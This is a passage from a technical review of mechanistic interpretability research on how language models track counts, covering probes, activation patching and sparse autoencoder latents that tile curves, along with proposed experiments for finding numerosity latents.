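Commas are a serious confound because they encode the count more reliably than the items do. In mixed lists, every comma after the first decodes as the number of the next item with a probability of at least 0.90. Hasani and colleagues replaced the activations of all the commas with those of the first one. In uniform lists, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.26 with three items and by at least 0.97 with six or more.

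The commas also affect the models' answers without any patching. Qwen was right on about 92% of ordinary uniform lists, but when Hasani and colleagues repeated some of the commas, its accuracy fell to 8% or 17%, depending on the question's position. When the lists had no commas, Qwen was right at least 97% of the time, so it can count repeated words without them. Llama was right on at most 25% of uniform lists without commas.

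Position in the text is easier to rule out as an explanation. When a list contains two apples, three oranges and four peaches in separate groups, the last item of each group decodes as 2, 3 and 4, so the model keeps a separate count for each type. If the apples return after a long enough gap, their count restarts, so in a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple decodes as 4, not 6. But if only one other item interrupts the apples, the count continues.

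The count is closer to the length of the latest run of apples than to the total number of apples, and it can't be a position in the list because it restarts. Qwen still correctly answered about 88% of questions about one fruit in mixed lists with repeated fruits. Either few of those lists had gaps long enough to cause a restart, or the model can combine several runs when it answers.

Mixed lists also show that the counts aren't always specific to a type. The list "apple, peach, fig" has only one of each fruit, yet "fig" decodes as 3. The question here was about the total number of items, so what the model counts may depend on the question.

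*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested whether seven open models count items or tokens, using lists of 3 to 15 items separated by spaces. Some lists used common words and others used random strings of letters and digits, which take about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models did better on the strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, whereas a model that counted tokens should have done much worse. The strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, which may have helped.

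Qwen2.5-32B also tended to count whole items rather than words when some items had more than one word. When the list had an even number of items, it gave the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. When the list had an odd number of items, it usually gave neither count.

### Shifting the count in six open models

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models could count identical items before they were wrong more often than right. The median was 50 and the best result was 627. These results are hard to reconcile with a running count that gains only a few counts every few layers, because it would soon run out of layers.

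A linear probe on the last token of the prompt gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in the early layers of six open-weight models. Its accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters and included Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 26B and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Changing the count along the probe's direction at that token had almost no effect on the answer in any model, so a model may not use the count where a probe reads it well. In three of the models, the answer did change when Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item in the list, from the middle layers onward. It changed by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item's worth of shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect.

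This result partly passes the intervention test because the answer moves in the right direction, but by less than intended. The chosen directions may encode only part of the count, or the model may combine the count with other evidence about the list. The intervention had no effect on the other three models. Past the list length at which a model usually starts to miscount, the effect fell to at most 0.1 per item.

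At that point, the early layers still hold a weak signal of how many items there are, but the later layers no longer convert it into an answer. In five of the six models, the early probe's estimate still rose with the true number, at 30% to 50% of its earlier rate. In all six, the estimate at the last layer fell as the true number rose.

Copying complete activations worked better than shifting a few directions. Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last 8 to 12 items of one sequence with those from another, then let the model continue with new items. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Control transplants left the count unchanged, as expected.

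They also ran the most direct control for length, placing a target item a varying number of times among other items so that the count and the total length could differ. Probes could decode both quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so an autoencoder could learn separate latents for the number of targets and the length of the list. Only 10% to 48% of the models' own answers on these lists were correct, at counts they handled easily when all the items were identical.

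The results of the format test fit less well with a count of abstract items, which should not depend so much on how the items are written. One commercial model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. In a comparison of 16 models, differences between models explained most of the variation in counting limits, and the symbols explained only 6%. Among the six open models, however, the symbols explained 30%.

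The results on types of item are more encouraging. Hasani and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations at each list position, took the difference between two averages, and added it to an item:

x′ = x + μ_j − μ_i

Adding the difference between positions 3 and 6 should make the third apple act like the sixth. Shifts of one to four positions scored 0.60 to 0.85. When Hasani and colleagues computed these differences from lists of fruit and applied them to lists of animals, the model gave the predicted answer 68% of the time on average. At least part of the count therefore doesn't depend on what the model is counting, although both categories appeared in the same kind of list.

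### A readable count and a wrong answer

Models can miscount very short lists even when a probe can decode the correct count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

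In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe predicted the number of repetitions with an R² above 0.99 after the first layer. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feedforward layers at about 85% to 93% of the models' depth, which seem to write a fixed number regardless of the list's length. Setting the responsible layer's output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B never produced the correct answer for ten apples. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the layer's output with its average from lists of ten different words worked better. The model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, so it was right three times and off by one otherwise.

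This shows that the late layer contributes to the error, but the probe is weaker evidence that the model represents a count. Each "apple" is one token and the rest of the prompt stays the same, so the number of apples determines the length of the prompt. A probe that reads the position of the last token would do equally well. Venkatesh's prompts offer a better test, because some have a single "banana" among nine apples. On these lists, a probe for apples should give 9 and a probe for length should give 10. Qwen2.5-3B answers 10, as a model that relied on length would.

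Ait Hou and colleagues found that models fail in different ways on identical lists. They used the same 1,300 prompts for all seven models:

- Qwen2.5-32B often gives an even number when the true number is odd. On common words, it was right for every list of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11. Gemma 2 27B has a similar, weaker tendency.
- OLMo 2 32B concentrates its wrong answers on a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11.
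- When Llama 3.1 70B is wrong, its answer is nearly always too small.

When a model was wrong, a probe on the activations at the answer position still gave the true number 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, the probe was right about 7% of the time.

When Ait Hou and colleagues trained the probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its predictions levelled off at about ten and were never right. But when they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of training, the probe usually identified that length. If the count were a strength code, a linear probe should be able to extend it beyond ten. The result fits a tiling or a curve better, where higher counts use directions absent from the probe's training data. An autoencoder might then have different latents for different ranges of item counts, as with characters in a line.

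A similar gap appears when models count from images. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* used pictures of Go boards and found that linear probes could still recover the quantity well beyond the range on which the models had learned to count, even though the models' answers failed there.

The late layers don't always fail for the same reason. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the output of a late feedforward layer and halved its size. This corrected 20% to 25% of the tested errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen2.5-32B, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A latent that explains a wrong count in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another.

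Dai and Fan describe an error that may reflect how models store larger counts. Past its counting limit, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and its last digit stayed correct. When the model had to write the digits separately, 42 of 58 wrong answers were 100 short, so the error doesn't come from how it writes the final number. Perhaps the model stores a large count in parts, much as it can represent a numeral by its last digit and its size. But Gemini reasons before it answers, so the error could also occur in its reasoning text.

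### What written reasoning changes

Asking a model to list the items before it gives the total removes many of these errors. In Ait Hou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B counted about 98% to 100% of lists correctly when they wrote the items out first, and the difference between odd-length and even-length lists disappeared.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied what happens to the stored count when a model reasons in this way. They hid records about cities in long passages and asked how many there were. They could vary the number of records while keeping the passage at about 10,000 tokens, so the length of the text no longer indicated the count. The records were also separated by ordinary prose instead of commas. Position remains a partial confound, because the more records a model has read, the further into the passage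 it usually is.

Without written reasoning, models did well only with a few records. In 1,000-token passages, the median accuracy across 12 groups of models was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. When the model answered, some attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once. With written reasoning, the model listed the records one by one, and other heads attended mainly to the next record on the list.

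The stored counts were also more distinct in the model's reasoning than in the passage. Shan and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of records seen so far, then assigned new activations to the nearest average. In Qwen3-8B, this identified the count 46% of the time at the records in the passage and 98% of the time at the items in the reasoning. However, the comparison used reasoning in which the model had numbered its items, so some of the improvement could come from reading the numeral it had just written.

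In their patching experiment, the researchers used reasoning without numbers to remove this cue. They copied the activations from one item in the model's list onto the item before it. If these activations hold the model's progress, the model should skip a record. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers copied an item's activations onto itself. In nearly all the successful trials, the model then continued correctly from the new place.

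The experiment doesn't show that the model was counting, though. As Shan and colleagues acknowledge, the copied activations also contain the name of the city. A model could find that city in the passage and move to the next record without tracking its position in the list. Copying activations between passages with different cities would help distinguish these explanations. If activations from the sixth item in one passage made the model treat a different city in the other passage as the sixth, the copied content could not explain the result.

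When the model answers, it depends on the list it has written. Shan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma when they set the activations of the original records to zero, but fell to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma when they zeroed those of the written list. Researchers looking for latents in a reasoning model would therefore have to examine the items it writes as well as those it reads.

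Reasoning helps much less when the items are identical. A model can copy out "Lisbon" and then look for the record after it, but a written "a" doesn't show which of 60 identical letters it refers to. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in how far they could count was zero. Among their six open models, reasoning raised this limit by 64% and 113% in two, left it unchanged in two others and lowered it by 40% in another.

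### How to identify a numerosity latent

An autoencoder study could begin with the items and commas of a list that follows a question, where these experiments found a count. It would first pass the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations at the sixth item to CountScope. If CountScope decodes 6 from the original activations but not from the reconstruction, the autoencoder has lost the count, and there is no point in searching its latents for it.

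The search would need lists in which the possible explanations disagree. The invented examples below all follow the question "How many apples are there?"

| List | Apples | All items | Words | Commas | Last run of apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple, apple, apple | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| apple apple apple | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| red apple, red apple, red apple | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| apple, pear, pear, apple, apple | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
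| apple, apple, pear, pear, pear, apple | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| pear, pear, pear | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A latent for three apples should activate about equally at the end of the first five lists and not at all at the end of the last. A latent for commas or for the latest run would activate in a different pattern. Varying the text before the list would also separate the count from position in the prompt. Researchers should look for latents that peak at one count as well as those that rise steadily, because the probe results suggest that a single rising latent is unlikely to cover the whole range.

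To pass the format test, the latents would have to respond the same way to three pears when the question is about pears, to three apples in a sentence, and ideally to three apples in a picture. Hasani and colleagues found running counts in both text and images, but their transfers from one list to another and from one image to another don't show that text and images share a representation. Text that contains the number word would need to be analyzed separately. A latent active on both "three" and the third apple would connect the numerosity to its name, but one active only on the third apple could still represent numerosity.

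Latents at the point where the model answers could be misleading. Dai and Fan found that the directions that carry the answer there work the same way when a model copies a number from the prompt, so a latent for "7" at that point might only prepare the model to write "7". The latents on the list items are better candidates for encoding the count, even if an automatic label describes them as lists of fruit.

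The intervention would set the candidate latents on the third apple to their usual values for the sixth, and leave everything else in the vector unchanged, including the part the autoencoder can't reconstruct. If two more apples follow, the model should answer 8 instead of 5. An answer of 6 would suggest that the latents promote a particular number without taking part in the count. Since copying one item failed in Hasani and colleagues' experiment, researchers may have to change several items and the commas between them. Changing the same number of other latents by a similar amount would serve as a control.

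In all these studies, the model has to state a number, so none fully tests whether it can use the count for something else. One such test would be to give the model a list of four apples and six pears and ask, "Are there more apples or pears?" If the model uses the counts to answer, raising the apple count from four to eight through the latents should change the answer to "apples", but raising it to five should not.

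## What the autoencoder itself contributes

The ten latents for line position in Claude cover overlapping stretches of a curve that the model itself represents. The curve is continuous, so the division into ten may come from the crosscoder, which has to rebuild it from a limited number of straight directions. The same may be true of any number latents found with a sparse autoencoder. One continuous quantity in the model might show up as two latents in one autoencoder and twenty in another.

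### Tiling a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle. Four latents can do this exactly, one for each direction along the two axes. But the loss kept falling as the researchers added more latents, each active on a shorter arc, and it could take dozens of latents for the loss to level off.

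A simplified version shows why extra latents help. Suppose that n latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and that only one can be active at a time. For a point at an angle δ from the nearest latent's direction, the best activation is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where δ = π/n:

largest squared error = sin²(π/n)

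Two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly, but activating the second increases the sparsity penalty. If each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, using one latent gives a lower loss than using two wherever its squared error is below 0.1, which is within about 18° of its direction.

| Latents | Largest squared error with one active | Share of the circle where one active latent is cheaper than two |
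|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.146 | 82% |
| 24 | 0.017 | 100% |

With four latents, most points activate two, and the ratio between them gives the position, as in a compositional code. With 24 latents on the same circle, every point activates only one, as in a local code. Raising the penalty has a similar effect to adding latents. At a penalty of 0.2 per latent, eight latents would be enough to make pairs unnecessary. This could explain why a sparser autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b separated the vague amounts more cleanly.

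Michaud and colleagues penalized the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents, but extra latents lower that penalty too. With four latents, exactly reconstructing a point halfway between two adjacent ones requires an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With 24 latents, the total is 1.01.

### Finer tiles or rarer features

An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so every extra tile on a common curve takes the place of a latent for something else. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

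Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it is present. If a feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough and more don't help. If it is a curve, the loss can keep falling gradually.

Suppose a quantity is present on 10% of tokens and one more tile would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.02. The tile would then lower the average loss per token by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. A latent for a property present on one token in a thousand might lower the loss there by 0.9, but this would lower the average by only 0.0009. Using a latent for the extra tile therefore reduces the average loss more, even though a researcher might learn more from the rare property.

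How many features an autoencoder misses as a result depends on two rates. In the model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. The researchers also simulated an extreme case in which the most common feature is a curve or surface that can absorb any number of latents and all the others are either present or absent. In this simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

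Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. For α, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly activation frequencies fall from the most common latents to the rarer ones in Gemma Scope. But under their definition, the slopes they measured, −0.74 and −0.57, should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative and the problem much less likely. A more speculative estimate of α, from the scaling laws of language models, is between 0.07 and 0.34.

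Michaud and colleagues' best evidence against runaway tiling is that the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension when the artificial data points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. This is probably because a latent has a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.97 selects points within 14° of the latent's direction at a distance of 1, but it selects points within 61° at a distance of 2 and none at 0.5. Narrow tiles therefore don't work at every distance, whereas latents along the axes do. Michaud and colleagues consider this version of the data more realistic because real features vary in strength.

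By this rule, the six-dimensional character count in Claude should have about 12 latents, close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found. But the match may be a coincidence. Because the curve ripples, some latents along its axes would be active on several separate stretches of the line, whereas each of the ten is active on only one.

Very fine tiling should also give neighbouring latents almost parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the autoencoder they examined closely, which had about 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning that they did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens.

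Many of the latents that were still active responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues cannot explain this but wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a curve and then lost latents that were too close together. Moderate tiling would not show up in this comparison, because neighbouring latents on a circle do not reach a similarity of 0.97 until there are about 26 of them.

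### Number latents in wider dictionaries

Clarke and colleagues found that in wider autoencoders, latents are active together less often and form smaller co-occurrence clusters. They measured this at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 49,152, and at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. At the same L0, doubling the width halves how often the average latent is active, so two independent latents are active together a quarter as often. But pairs that were active together more often than chance predicts also became less common, as the circle example would suggest. Clarke and colleagues propose that small autoencoders have to combine general latents because they have no room for specific ones.

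These results are averages over all latents. Clarke and colleagues did not check what happens to the clusters for vague amounts, number words or web addresses in wider autoencoders, so we don't know whether those mixtures break up. Cluster sizes are also hard to compare across autoencoders, because they depend on a threshold that the method sets separately for each one.

The count latents in Claude keep similar ranges in crosscoders of three sizes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call this tiling canonical and conclude that the runaway tiling described by Michaud and colleagues doesn't occur here. They attribute this to the start of the line, which provides a fixed point from which the other ranges follow. A circle has no such point, so its tiles could be positioned anywhere.

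Some count latents split by line width rather than into finer ranges. Three latents are active at character counts of roughly 20 to 45. One responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. On text wrapped at a single width, the third could look like an ordinary count latent. The replication in open models used only one width, so some of its latents could be of this kind.

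### Neither complete nor atomic

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "canonical" in a stricter sense, for a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). The recurring ranges in Claude are evidence only of uniqueness.

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test completeness. They insert a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller autoencoder already has, and the researchers can replace its counterparts there with the new latent instead of adding it. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2b.

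In GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one tended to improve the reconstruction if the latent's cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. Smaller autoencoders therefore miss some information altogether, so one that has no latent for a quantity may just be too small.

Some latents in the larger autoencoders each resembled several latents from smaller autoencoders. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can represent them with six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active. An autoencoder could likewise have a separate latent for each combination of number and animal, such as "three dogs" or "seven cats". A tuning curve measured only on sentences about dogs would then miss the latents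 for numbers of cats.

The researchers looked for such combinations by training meta-SAEs, sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the latents' directions instead of the model's activations. One latent for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Applied to number latents, a meta-SAE could show whether the direction for "seven" contains one part shared by all number words and another for approximate size. If so, the latents in a local code would be ordered by size in their directions, even though their activations don't show that order. The same analysis could test whether the latent for "one" has absorbed the part common to number words.

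Breaking a latent into parts doesn't prove that the parts are more fundamental. A meta-SAE with four latents could express most of the 24 directions on the circle as combinations of two latents, but those four latents would just tile the circle more coarsely. Nothing about the circle makes their directions more basic than any others.

### Coordinates on a curve or fragments of it

The best argument for latents is that they led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve in Claude. The team had first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width, started with probes that read a single direction, and didn't expect the line width to be represented only at line breaks. The latents showed them which quantities to look for and where.

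Latents can also serve as local coordinates on the curve, as in the worked example where latents peak at 45 and 55 characters. Apart from reconstruction error, they contain the same information as the curve.

One reason to treat the curve as the real object is that it makes the explanation simpler. If ten latents covered the character count and ten more covered the line width, a full account of a boundary head could list up to 100 interactions between them. In terms of curves, the head performs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the latent-by-latent description a "complexity tax".

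*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives a philosophical argument against treating latents as the real parts of an activation. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and combining them would reproduce the words, but this would reveal nothing about what the words mean. Likewise, rebuilding a vector from latents does not by itself show that they are its meaningful parts.

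Grindrod also points out that there is always a third direction between any two. He doubts that anything meaningful lies halfway between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning. Quantities do have meaningful values in between, such as 50 characters between 45 and 55. Separate latents may therefore suit topics better than counts.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's outputs also changed smoothly, which is causal evidence for the curves. This doesn't show that the model represents vague amounts or number words in the same way.

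To describe a curve, a researcher usually also has to know the quantity in advance. Gurnee and colleagues could average Claude's activations at each character count because the count was easy to calculate, but it is less clear which number to assign to a phrase like "many of".

Autoencoders sometimes capture a curve instead of tiling it. In capture, as Bhalla and colleagues define it, a small, fixed group of latents is active all along the curve and spans the space that contains it. They tested this on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, using autoencoders with 512 latents. Capture was best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of latents. With many more, redundant latents were active at each point and individual latents became less specific. Autoencoders trained on language models also showed a mixture of capture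 and tiling, so there may be no neat set of tuning curves to find.

### Predictions for a compositional number code

The latents for "some of" and "all of" in Gemma-2-2b could correspond to two separate features that the model combines, or each could cover a wide section of a single curve of proportions. A wider autoencoder would not necessarily settle this, because it could learn a latent for "many of" in either case. That latent could cover a narrower section of the curve, or it could represent a combination of the two features, as a latent for "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

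Retraining the autoencoder from different initializations would be more informative. Two real features should produce the same two directions each time, while latents that tile a curve could have different directions in each run. But "some of" and "all of" might fix the ends of a curve, as the start of the line seems to fix one end in Claude, so stable directions would be only weak evidence for separate features.

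The existing activations could show whether the path from "some of" to "all of" is straight. Suppose each latent has an activation of 1 at its own end and 0 at the other. Their sum stays at 1 along a straight path, but on a quarter circle it rises to 1.41 in the middle, where both activations are 0.71. The comparison would need averages over many sentences, because overall strength also varies with context.

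An intervention could then test whether the model depends on the curve. Starting from "some of", raising the "all of" latent to 1 gives a vector that points to the middle of the quarter circle but is 41% too long. Setting both latents to 0.71 gives the same direction at the right length. If only the ratio between the latents matters, both changes should have the same effect on the proportion the model reports. If later layers depend on vectors being on the curve, the second should work better. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with individual latents is often unreliable because it pushes activations off the curve.

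### Searching for curves directly

Bhalla and colleagues also developed a way to find groups of latents that together cover a curve, without labelled data. They record only whether each latent is active and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and 0 if not, hᵢ reflects how often it is active, and the second sum runs over all pairs. After accounting for the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

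Negative couplings matter because distant tiles on a curve are rarely active together, so a search for co-occurring latents misses them. On the artificial data, the groups found with the Ising model matched the true shapes. In a language model, the method found both new curves and ones the researchers already knew from labelled data. The researchers warn that the method is unreliable when latents respond to several unrelated things.

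Rare latents are also difficult to group. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in 100,000 would be active together only once in 10 billion tokens, so never seeing them together is very weak evidence that they are negatively coupled. For number latents, one could reduce this problem by restricting the text to number words. Negative couplings might then group the latent for "one" in Gemma-2-2b with the latents for "two" to "ten". But any set of alternative words could produce the same pattern, so the group would still have to pass the order test.

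*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) changes the autoencoder so that its latents depend on products of the vector's coordinates instead of only on weighted sums. A single latent can therefore compute x² + y², which has the same value everywhere on a circle, and respond to the whole circle without dividing it into tiles.

The paper's examples of curves and surfaces came from about an hour of filtering. The first four latents, unfiltered, were less tidy. One responded to "world", "global" and "international" on one side and to "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other. Even a method designed to find curves can therefore join unrelated concepts, and a candidate number curve would need the same controls for word identity, frequency and position as an ordinary latent.
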